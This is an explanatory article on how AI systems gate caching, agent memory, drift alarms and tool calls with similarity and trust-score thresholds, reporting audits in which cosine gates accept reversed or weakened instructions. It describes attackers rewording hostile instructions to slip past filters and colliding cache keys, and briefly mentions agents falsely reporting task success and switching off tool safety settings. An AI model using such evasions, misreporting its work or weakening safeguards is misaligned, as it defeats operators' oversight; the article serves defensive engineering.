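# Gating AI system behaviour on similarity and trust scores: how the thresholds are set, how they drift and how they are bypassed

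## How a score-based gate works

A score-based gate computes a number for an input and allows or refuses something by comparing that number with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. AI systems use many such gates, for example to decide whether a chatbot may reuse an old answer for a new question, which of an assistant's saved notes reach its next reply, whether a face unlocks an account, or whether an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) may call a tool. Older access checks mostly rely on exact comparison, such as whether a typed password is correct. Exact comparison works badly on language, voices and faces, because two people rarely phrase a question identically and no two photos of a face are the same. A score allows for that variation, and the threshold sets how much is accepted.

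A score-based gate converts an input into a form it can measure, scores it against a reference, compares the score with a threshold, and then allows or refuses an action. Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describes this sequence in Apigee, a commercial gateway that sits between applications and the language models they use. Apigee's semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses one when a new query is close enough to an old one. When a request arrives, a lookup policy extracts the user's prompt and converts it into a list of numbers. The system then searches for earlier prompts with similar numbers. If it finds one whose answer is still in the cache, the gateway returns that answer without running the model.

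A designer also has to decide what the gate does when the score calculation fails. The cache design in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) treats a score that is not a finite number as a miss, just like a score below the threshold, so the model generates a new answer. If such scores counted as hits, the cache would return a stored answer whenever the calculation failed.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

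The list of numbers is an embedding, and the model that produces it is an encoder. An encoder for text tends to place sentences with similar meanings near one another, so that closeness between two lists can stand in for closeness between two texts. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, define a cache hit in these terms: the embeddings of the new query and a stored one are "close enough" under some measure. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

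cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings position by position, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of their vector lengths. The score runs from -1 to 1, and 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system whose encoder produced 256 numbers per text, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose one text has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and another has (2, 2, 1). The top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each embedding has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the bottom is 3×3 = 9. The cosine similarity is 8/9, about 0.889, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 27 degrees. This pair would pass a gate with a threshold of 0.85 but not one with a threshold of 0.90.

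Cosine similarity ignores length, so (2, 4, 4) would score the same as (1, 2, 2). Many systems therefore scale every embedding to length 1 first, which makes the cosine equal to the top of the fraction. The straight-line distance between two scaled embeddings is √(2(1 − cos)), here about 0.471, so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by highest cosine. A gate that uses distance must therefore accept scores below its threshold instead of above it. Microsoft's *llm-semantic-cache-lookup policy*, the manual page for a cache in its Azure cloud, warns that lower values of its threshold demand a closer match. An engineer who reused a strict cosine threshold there would get a very loose gate.

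### Where such gates stand

A gate can check agent memory, the text that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones, both when it is saved and when it is retrieved. For saving, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends in *Secure agent memory and state* that every write go through a validation pipeline. It warns against storing a model's output without a confidence threshold or a grounding check, which tests whether source material supports the output. For retrieval, the gate is a minimum relevance score, and memories that score below it are left out of the results. *Search Memories*, the documentation for Mem0's agent memory service, describes a score between 0 and 1 that combines similarity of meaning, keyword matches and matches on named people or things.

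The semantic cache applies the same test to whole answers. A drift guard applies it to an agent's instructions. Software that rewrites those instructions, for instance to shorten them, can compare the new version's embedding with the original's and raise an alarm if they are too far apart. The system that Frias audited had such a guard in production.

Face and fingerprint recognition follow the same steps, with a sensor in place of a text box. According to the July 2025 Digital Identity Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system compares the sensor's measurement with a stored reference. Measurements vary because of noise and differences in how people present themselves to the sensor, so an acceptance threshold sets how large a difference still counts as the same person.

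Gates on tool calls often use a trust score, a number meant to express how far a source, user, agent or stored item can be relied on. The score summarises a record of conduct rather than comparing two texts or faces. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents free software that rates agents from 0 to 1000. A Japanese tutorial by volunteers at Microsoft, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, shows the gate allowing one call and refusing another. The agent starts at 500 and the rule refuses calls only below 500, so its request for the weather in Tokyo succeeds. The demonstration program then deducts 150 points to simulate suspicious data access. At 350, the same agent's equally harmless request for the weather in Seattle fails.

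### False acceptance and false rejection

Any such gate can let through something it should have refused (a false acceptance) or refuse something it should have let through (a false rejection). The form these errors take depends on what the gate controls.

| What the gate controls | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to agent memory | False or hostile text enters the store | The agent loses a true and useful fact |
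| Retrieving from agent memory | Irrelevant or stale text reaches the model | The model answers without a note it needed |
| Reusing a cached answer | The user gets the answer to a different question | The operator pays for an avoidable model call |
| Checking a rewritten instruction | An altered instruction passes as the original | A faithful paraphrase sets off the alarm |
| Recognising a user | A stranger gets in | The owner has to try again |
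| Permitting a tool call | A compromised agent acts | A sound agent's work stops |

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *MemBoost* (2026) points out that in a cache, a false hit harms correctness, while a false miss only forgoes a saving. This favours a strict threshold, but a stricter threshold also reduces the savings that are the reason for having a cache. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) found that a cache with a loose fixed threshold served wrong answers on 11–34% of requests in public benchmarks. A human check in the same work found that the benchmarks' labels were unreliable for very similar queries and overstated the absolute error rates, so the true figures are probably lower.

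For memory, it also matters whether an error occurs at retrieval or at writing. A bad retrieval spoils the current reply, but a bad write stays in the store and can influence every later session that reads it, as AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns. Cloudflare's *Result controls*, which documents a search service, notes that a lower retrieval threshold finds more of the relevant material but may bring in more that is irrelevant.

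For recognising people, NIST sets a stricter limit on admitting strangers than on rejecting the owner, because a rejected owner can repeat the measurement or use another method. Its guidelines require that at most one in 10,000 impostor comparisons end in a match (a false match). They recommend that fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons fail (a false non-match), a limit 500 times as high.

NIST's false match rate is a share of impostor attempts, whereas the 11–34% for caches is a share of all requests, so the two cannot be compared directly. A low error rate per comparison can also mean a high error rate per attempt. If a system compared one stranger with 10,000 enrolled people, and each comparison independently carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, the stranger would match somebody about 63% of the time. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) describes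 untargeted attacks that work this way, in which the attacker only needs to match any one of the stored templates. A semantic cache has a similar problem when it searches its whole store for each new query. Microsoft's cache policy lets operators divide the store by user or group, which reduces the number of entries each query can match.

### Gates that admit and gates that block

A cache, a face lock and a drift guard admit inputs that resemble something the system already trusts, while other gates refuse inputs that resemble something bad. A June 2026 Microsoft post on AI memory describes classifiers that inspect content for malicious instructions and remove them before Microsoft 365 Copilot saves anything. In Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, about the protocol through which many agents find and use tools, the governance toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and for names that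 imitate those of other tools. A gate can also reject a harmless input because of high similarity. A redundancy filter in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, drops a document that is too similar to one the system already holds.

The same threshold change has opposite effects on the two designs. If the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.90, an admitting gate starts refusing the pair that scored 0.889, and a blocking gate starts letting it through.

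Attackers try to raise the score at a gate that admits high-scoring inputs and lower it at a gate that blocks them. *LaCache* (2026) describes the first case, in which an adversary can move a query's key, the embedding a cache uses to look it up, into the region where it collides with someone else's. To get past a filter for malicious instructions, the attacker rewords the text until it no longer resembles a known attack but still works. This second task is often easier, because a blocking gate admits anything unfamiliar and a new kind of attack may pass without any tuning, whereas an attacker facing an admitting gate has to reach the one small region it accepts.

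A system can combine a gate that passes high scores with one that rejects them. NIST requires face recognition to include presentation attack detection, which checks for photographs, masks and other artefacts held up to the sensor. An impostor using a printed photograph of the owner then has to score high enough on the face match and low enough on the attack detector to get through.

### Resemblance and possession of a secret

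A similarity match accepts any input close enough to the reference, so an outsider who knows roughly what the reference looks like can try to produce an input that passes. A password or digital signature check tests whether someone holds a secret, and a password with one wrong character fails as completely as a random string.

NIST calls biometric comparison probabilistic and the other authentication factors deterministic, and it states that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on what they touch. NIST adds that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, since the tests behind it use impostors who make no effort to look like the owner. A false match rate of one in 10,000 equals the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try, but a picture of the owner improves an attacker's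 odds only against the face lock.

A compromised biometric is also harder to replace. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* calls biometric data inherently irrevocable once compromised. NIST says that schemes protecting stored templates can provide a form of revocation, but that few are available. Its guidelines allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, something the person has. The same weakness is plainer in text gates, since the stored questions in a shop's cache are mostly ones that any customer could think of.

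Stored text can also carry a key-based check. AWS recommends HMAC signatures on agent memory, which the system verifies at every read. An HMAC is a short code calculated from the text and a secret key, so someone who alters the text without the key cannot produce the matching code. A valid signature shows only that an entry has not changed since the system signed it, so a false memory that got past the write gate will still pass the check.

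A system can use cryptographic keys and trust scores for different purposes. The Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, gives each agent a cryptographic identity to establish which agent is calling, and a trust score to express how far the operator is willing to rely on it.

### Trust decisions in NIST SP 800-207

Network security had terms for this second kind of decision before AI agents made it common. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020) describes networks in which a request doesn't get access just because it comes from inside the perimeter. A component called the policy engine runs a "trust algorithm" on each request. The inputs include the request itself, what the organisation knows about the person or program making it, the state of the device, the requirements of the resource, and reports of current threats.

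NIST separates trust algorithms first by how they combine these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource. A score-based algorithm gives each input a value and a weight, adds them into a confidence level, and grants access if the total exceeds the resource's threshold. A high value on one input can therefore make up for a low value on another. Suppose identity carries a weight of 0.5, device health 0.3 and location 0.2, and a request rates 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9 on them. The total is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the request succeeds despite the low device rating, while a criteria-based rule that required a healthy device would refuse it. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* takes a criteria-based approach to memory writes, calling for checks that the caller has authority and that the user intended the memory.

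NIST allows a low score to reduce privileges instead of blocking access outright, for example by giving permission to read a file but not to change it. *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 50 studies, adds a request for further authentication to the possible outcomes. It also finds NIST's account of the trust algorithm largely conceptual, and NIST leaves the weights and thresholds to each organisation. NIST expects an initial "tuning" phase in which legitimate requests fail and administrators adjust the settings. The rules also differ when a score equals the threshold, because NIST grants access when the score is greater than the threshold, while the tutorial refuses only scores below it. Agents in the tutorial start at exactly 500, the threshold for a weather request, so under NIST's wording a new agent's request would be refused.

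Algorithms also differ in whether they use a user's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attacker who stays within the permissions of a stolen account. A contextual algorithm also takes recent behaviour into account. NIST gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. A contextual algorithm may send an alert if the requests suddenly exceed 100, even though each would pass on its own. This requires the policy engine to keep a record of every user and program, and NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the infrastructure can support that.

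The two distinctions are independent, and Microsoft's toolkit falls on both sides of the second. Its trust scores depend on an agent's past behaviour: they fall after violations and can recover with compliance. Under one setting that Microsoft (2026) describes, an agent's unplanned action goes ahead but lowers its trust score and triggers an alert. But as of April 2026, the toolkit evaluated each tool call separately and did not link permitted calls that might together do harm. An agent that opened a hundred personnel records through a hundred permitted calls would commit no violation, and its score would not change unless another rule counted the calls.

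## What a similarity score measures

A drift guard should raise an alarm when rewriting has changed the meaning of an instruction. A semantic cache should reuse an answer only if it is right for the new question. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, which is only indirect evidence of either property. A gate that relies on it therefore works only to the extent that this closeness correlates with what the operator wants to enforce.

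*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes being relevant from having the same meaning. Most semantic search only needs texts on the subject of the query. Other applications must accept a text only if it expresses the same proposition as the reference, and must reject near misses that attach a description to the wrong thing, swap who did what to whom, or add or remove a "not". Caches and drift guards need this stricter kind of match. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces the rise of cosine similarity to document search in the 1970s, when it let systems rank documents by subject without long documents distorting the result.

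### Thresholds in shipped software

In August 2026, Frias audited gates that need the stricter match. A keyword search found 36 places in software code that looked like such gates. Frias opened 11 and found that 9 compared a cosine with a fixed threshold, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. The audit shows that the pattern exists in shipped software but not how common it is, because the search did not sample code at random.

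| Component | Threshold, as a cosine | What the gate has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in the audited system | 0.60 | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? |
| Answer evaluator in LlamaIndex | 0.80 | Is this answer correct? |
| A semantic cache | 0.80 | May the system reuse this answer? |
| Drift alarm recommended by a vendor | 0.85 | Has the meaning of this text drifted? |
| Redundancy filter in LangChain | 0.95 | Does this document repeat another one? |

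Frias found thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40 in the code of memory gates. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to documents, would by default count two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.82 as the same answer, while one vendor's drift rule would treat them as having drifted apart.

### Why a reversal changes so few words

A writer usually reverses an instruction by inserting or swapping a word or two, but replaces nearly every word to restate it faithfully in fresh language. Jaccard overlap measures this difference by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. "Do not delete the backup files" and "Delete the backup files" share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67, though they give opposite instructions. "Leave the saved copies alone" asks for much the same as the first sentence but shares only "the" with it, one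 of ten words, for an overlap of 0.10. In Frias's texts, natural reversals overlapped with their originals at about 0.72 and full restatements at about 0.06.

A score that follows wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful restatement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a different encoder, SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars yields a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the cosine to 0.98. A gate with a threshold of 0.97 would reject the harmless change and accept the negation. The sentence's length contributes, since a single "not" is a small part of more than forty words.

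The same pattern spoils the obvious way of testing a gate. If a tester writes some natural reversals and some natural paraphrases and compares their scores, the two groups differ in wording as well as in meaning, and the result can't show which difference the encoder responded to. Frias therefore built pairs that cross agreement in meaning with overlap in wording. Each original text has four variants, which for the backup instruction might look like this:

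| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Do not delete any backup files" | "Leave the saved copies alone" |
| Opposite instruction | "Delete the backup files" | "Wipe every archived document" |

The real corpus had ten originals for each of two tasks, 80 pairs in all. One task was to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other was to decide whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias balanced the word overlap before loading any encoder, so that no encoder could influence the choice of pairs. The test covered nine configurations of seven encoder models, including the configuration that the audited system used in production.

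### What the nine configurations could tell apart

Frias reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 means every same-meaning pair scores higher than every opposite-meaning pair, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well the score can separate the two kinds of pair before anyone chooses one.

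Frias tested nine configurations on two tasks. When pairs with opposite meanings but similar words were compared with pairs that agreed in different words, as in a naive test, AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations and never above 0.040. With word overlap held equal, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about chance. All nine configurations separated similar wording from different wording almost perfectly, at 0.975 or better, partly because Frias had set the two levels of overlap far apart. With a narrower gap, that figure fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

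Some encoders were much better at telling a full reversal from a paraphrase with the same high word overlap. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across both tasks, so their embeddings evidently encode the difference between "do" and "do not". These estimates are imprecise, however, and the confidence interval around the best result, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

Frias dropped an early claim that embeddings in general move less when a statement is reversed than when it is restated. The reversal had moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, but the reversals also shared far more words with the originals than the restatements did. With word overlap held equal, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

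*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar in models that match images with captions. Subtracting a phrase's embedding from that of its negation left a vector about 31% as long as a whole embedding, pointing in a fairly consistent direction whatever the phrase was about. The paper concludes that the encoder does represent negation and that the failure lies in how the similarity score uses the embedding. A cosine reduces hundreds of numbers to one, so a small, consistent difference can easily be outweighed by the many positions that agree.

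A fixed threshold reduces accuracy further. In Frias's test, the best threshold for pairs with similar wording differed from the best threshold for pairs with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. A gate has no information about which kind of pair it has received. Frias applied five shipped thresholds (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to all nine configurations and both tasks, giving 90 combinations, and measured balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of agreeing pairs that the gate accepts and the share of opposing pairs that it refuses. A gate that accepts everything therefore scores 0.5. The best combination scored 0.700 and the median was 0.525.

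### The drift guard that raised no alarm

The guard in the audited system measured drift as 1 minus the cosine, with a threshold of 0.4. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it raised no alarm for any of them. Of the rewrites, 26 came from a set written within the project and 30 from a set written in a separate session without access to the project's texts or code. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness. Its cosine was 0.9608, which is a drift of only 0.0392.

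The 56 harmful rewrites had cosine similarities between 0.832 and 0.9997, so a threshold of 0.60 would have flagged none of them. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the 15 faithful rewrites Frias also tested scored in an overlapping range, from 0.869 to 0.993. Even a threshold chosen using the test labels reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58.

Some edits were harder to detect than negation, the usual example of what embeddings miss. Negation had an AUROC of 0.433 in the project's own set and 0.442 in the separately written one, somewhat below chance. Changes to a quantity or unit scored 0.160 and 0.067, and weakening an obligation, as from "must" to "should", scored 0.000 and 0.125. The 0.000 means that every weakened instruction in the project's set scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. These edits are dangerous for an agent that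 follows written rules because the new text still reads like a rule on the same subject.

The components from public frameworks had similar trouble at their default settings. The LlamaIndex evaluator accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When a document disagreed with one the system already held, LangChain's filter dropped it as redundant in 20% to 90% of cases, so a model using the remaining documents would see only one side. Frias found no case in four framework test suites where two texts share their wording but lead to different decisions, so a gate with this fault could pass every test and still be shipped.

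### Repairs and the limits of the audit

Frias wrote down predictions for two repairs before trying them. The simpler repair kept the gate and replaced the encoder with mxbai, which had done well in the balanced test. It failed, as Frias had predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the project's set and 0.433 on the separately written set. A better encoder doesn't change the fact that, in natural text, reversals keep most of the original words and restatements don't.

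The other repair added word overlap as a second input so that the gate could adjust for it. This gate scored 0.750 on the project's set but 0.533 on the held-out set, where it needed 0.70 to pass and Frias had expected it to. It failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites overlapped with their originals by 0.11 to 0.50 in one set and by 0.06 to 0.79 in the other. A team that tested only on its own examples would have seen the 0.750 and shipped a gate that performed close to chance on someone else's text.

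An earlier experiment replaced the cosine with a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from or contradicts the other. AUROC dropped from 0.831 to 0.533. Retraining the encoder to notice near misses is another option, but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* reports that this makes the encoder worse at finding relevant texts outside its training material. An operator who uses one encoder for both search and gating would have to accept that loss or run separate encoders.

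The audit is small. Each design cell holds ten pairs, one annotator labelled them, and Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end. A single language model under one operator generated the texts, which are mostly short software or clinical instructions. Language-model agents did the adversarial review of the claims, and no independent group of people has repeated the work. The ranking of encoders could easily change with more pairs. The drift guard result is more reliable, because all 56 harmful rewrites scored at least 0.23 too high to trigger the alarm, and a few wrong labels would not change that. It is not known how many other systems run a guard with the same fault.

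### The same number from different encoders

Even as a measure of similarity in meaning, a cosine of 0.8 means different things with different encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

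| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rate at least 0.8 | The same share after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Replacing all-mpnet with gte-base and leaving the threshold at 0.8 would turn a strict gate into one that accepts five pairs in six. No error message would appear, and gte-base's ranking of the pairs is slightly closer to the human ranking than all-mpnet's.

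The differences arise because encoders don't spread their embeddings evenly in all directions. If they did, unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that embeddings crowd into a narrow cone instead. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. These were representations of single words inside a language model, where the effect is stronger than in an encoder made for comparing sentences. But sentence encoders have cones too, each with its own width, so each has its own typical score for unrelated texts.

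Ethayarajh suspected that the cone was a by-product of how these models take context into account. You's review cites later work that found embeddings spread nearly evenly in some larger models, so the cone depends on a model's architecture and training. The review also describes hubs, which are embeddings that lie close to a disproportionate number of others regardless of subject. A cached question whose embedding was a hub would keep matching unrelated queries.

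A separate argument is that some cosines are arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a standard recommendation method that gives every user and item an embedding. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings, which is the numerator in the cosine formula. Under one common way of training, nothing fixes the scale of the individual positions in these embeddings. Multiplying the first position of every item by 3 and dividing the first position of every user by 3 would leave all the predictions unchanged.

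Rescaling the embeddings can change the cosines between items without changing the model's predictions. Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate makes them (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a dot product of 8 and lengths of √10, so the cosine becomes 0.8. If the users' first coordinate is divided by 3 to compensate, a user at (2, 1) moves to (2/3, 1), and the predicted interest in the two films remains 3 and 1. Both versions therefore fit the training data equally well, even though the films appear unrelated in one and similar in the other. For a special case of the model, Steck and colleagues show that one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

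Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training applies several such constraints at once, but they don't prove it. They also show that a different training penalty produces unique cosines, but leave open whether those measure meaning well.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but disputes the general warning. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, stretching a single position would break that rule, so the ambiguity disappears. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already altered their directions. Bouhsine concedes that many recommender systems have the fault but says that popular sentence encoders normalise during training. Steck and colleagues had already listed training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two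 sides differ mainly over how widely the warning applies, and Bouhsine's side looks stronger for most text gates.

Even a uniquely determined cosine isn't comparable across encoders. Most text encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes the others apart, and how far they move depends on the training settings. Tacheny links the high scores of e5-base to one such setting, an unusually low "temperature" of 0.01. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* shows that processing fewer examples at once, in smaller batches, pushes unrelated pairs further apart. Neither setting is related to what a later gate is supposed to protect.

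Calibration can correct the scale of the scores, but it doesn't change their order. Tacheny fitted a rising curve for each of six encoders to convert its cosines into human ratings, and afterwards a threshold of 0.8 meant nearly the same thing for all six. But if "administer" outscores a faithful paraphrase of "withhold" before calibration, it still does afterwards. The human ratings themselves may not treat a reversal of meaning as a large difference. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the standard definition behind such ratings rests mainly on shared topic and leaves negation out. Tacheny's curves also gave values that were too low on two collections of sentences that people had rated under different instructions. Tacheny warns that a calibrated score does not estimate the probability that a cached answer is correct.

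### Relevance and permission

An agent can retrieve a memory that is true, current and on the subject of the request, but that it should not use. For example, a user who asks for help with an email to their manager about working hours may have told the agent months ago about a medical condition that affects those hours. The match is correct, but the user may not want the condition mentioned in the email.

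Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe this as a gap between similarity and admissibility. The usual memory search ranks stored memories by cosine similarity and passes the top few, say k of them, to the model. Their definition of a failure has two conditions:

rank(S(q, v)) ≤ k and A(m, x) = 0

S is the cosine similarity between the embedding q of the request x and the embedding v of the memory m. A is 1 if m may properly influence x, and 0 otherwise. A failure is a memory that ranks among the top k but has an A of 0. The ranking step does not estimate A. It also has no fixed threshold. The cutoff is the score of the kth-ranked memory, so a request still receives k memories even when no stored memory is suitable.

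The experiments covered three memory frameworks (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS), the personal agent OpenClaw and six language models. Each trial stored truthful information about a user and then gave the agent a new task. In 200 cases, the memory came from an unrelated part of the user's life. Another 200 tested for sycophancy, meaning that the agent agreed with the user's stored opinion when the task called for an objective answer. Another 105 tested whether remembered traits such as impatience led the agent to change the safety settings of a tool call, for example by switching off validation, logging or the option to undo a change. The language model GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. The table averages the published failure rates over the six models and gives the range across the four memory systems.

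| Failure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Information from an unrelated domain affects the answer | does not apply | 27–31% |
| The answer defers to the user's stored opinion | 19% | 40–45% |
| Safety settings of a tool call drift | 39% | 61–76% |

*Beyond Similarity* gives a tool-call rate without memory of 5.1% in its introduction, but its model-by-model results average 39%. Against the higher baseline, memory still increased drift in every model, but much of the drift had other causes. Leakage varied widely between models. With OpenClaw, unrelated memories affected 79.5% of Qwen-3-8B's answers but only 2.0% of GPT-5.1's. A capable model can evidently ignore much of what an indiscriminate search returns. GPT-5.1 was less reliable with tools, where OpenClaw's memory raised its failure rate from 28.6% to 37.1%.

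Other tests suggest that better matching would not remove the problem. PersistBench, the benchmark from which Zhang and colleagues took their leakage and sycophancy cases, originally placed memories straight into the prompt without a search. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports that the median failure rates across 18 models were 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested seven memory systems and found that retrieved memories often increased sycophancy where evidence should have settled the question. Some of the same systems helped on tasks that called for the user's preferences. With Qwen3-8B, A-Mem raised accuracy from 45.67% to 55.33% compared with supplying the full conversation. A stored opinion can help with one request and harm the response to another on the same subject, and it will score highly for both on a measure of shared subject.

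Zhang and colleagues tried to build permission into the score. Their filter, MemGate, is a small neural network that receives the embeddings of the request and a candidate memory. It multiplies each position of the memory's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the positions it has learned to associate with improper use. The system then recalculates the cosine similarity and re-ranks the memories. They trained the filter on 1,640 examples, each pairing a request with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

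With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the score on a test of useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. Sycophancy barely changed, from 33.5% to 31.5%, compared with 25.0% without memory. Tool-call failures fell from 62.9% to 54.3%, compared with 48.6% without memory. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and also graded these three kinds of failure, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's criteria for what is appropriate.

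MemGate can learn that medical notes rarely belong in work emails, because the texts show that pattern. Other permissions depend on facts outside the texts. For example, whether an agent may switch off the undo option in a company's software depends on who has authority over that software, which the embeddings of a request and of a note about the user's impatience may not show. According to *What to Admit and How to Present*, many existing filters mostly check whether a memory is worth keeping when it is saved and check whether it is relevant when it is retrieved, but don't separately decide what it may be used for.

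## How the threshold is chosen

Good and bad inputs have overlapping scores in practice, so almost every threshold lets through some bad inputs and blocks some good ones. To choose a threshold, an operator has to know how serious each kind of error is, how common bad inputs are and how many stored entries the gate compares with each input.

### Trading one error for the other

A gate that admits high-scoring inputs is meant to admit some inputs, called genuine here, and reject all others, called impostors. In an invented example, the average cosine similarity is 0.85 for genuine inputs and 0.70 for impostors. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

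| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.775 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.800 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.850 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 removes nearly all false acceptances, but the gate then rejects half of the genuine inputs. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires a score that moves the two curves further apart or makes them narrower.

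A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting the share of genuine inputs accepted against the share of impostors accepted at every possible threshold. A score that carries no information gives a diagonal line, and a perfect one reaches the corner where the gate accepts every genuine input and no impostors. The AUROC figures in Frias's audit are areas under such curves.

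A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable gate. The invented score has an AUROC of about 0.98, but to accept only one impostor in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for biometrics, it would need a threshold of about 0.886, which would reject 76% of genuine inputs. Comparing scores at the error rate an operator can tolerate is therefore more informative. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for detectors of false success, where an AI agent reports success on a task it has failed. When each detector could flag only 5% of runs, a small purpose-built classifier found 51% of the false successes and a language model acting as judge found 6%. At a 10% limit, the classifier found 72% and the language model 13%.

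The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. In the example it is 6.7%, at a threshold of 0.775. It is a convenient single figure for comparing two scores, but its threshold is rarely a good setting for a security gate, because a face lock set this way would admit one stranger in 15 in order to reject its owner only one time in 15.

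### The cost rule

A better threshold follows from the costs. Let π be the share of impostors among all inputs, and let g(s) and h(s) be the heights of the genuine and impostor curves at a score s. Among inputs with that score, impostors and genuine inputs occur in the proportions π × h(s) and (1 − π) × g(s). Accepting them all costs C_FA × π × h(s), where C_FA is the cost of one false acceptance. Refusing them all costs C_FR × (1 − π) × g(s), where C_FR is the cost of one false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

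g(s) / h(s) > (C_FA × π) / (C_FR × (1 − π))

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a genuine input is than an impostor to produce this score. The right side depends only on the costs and on how common impostors are.

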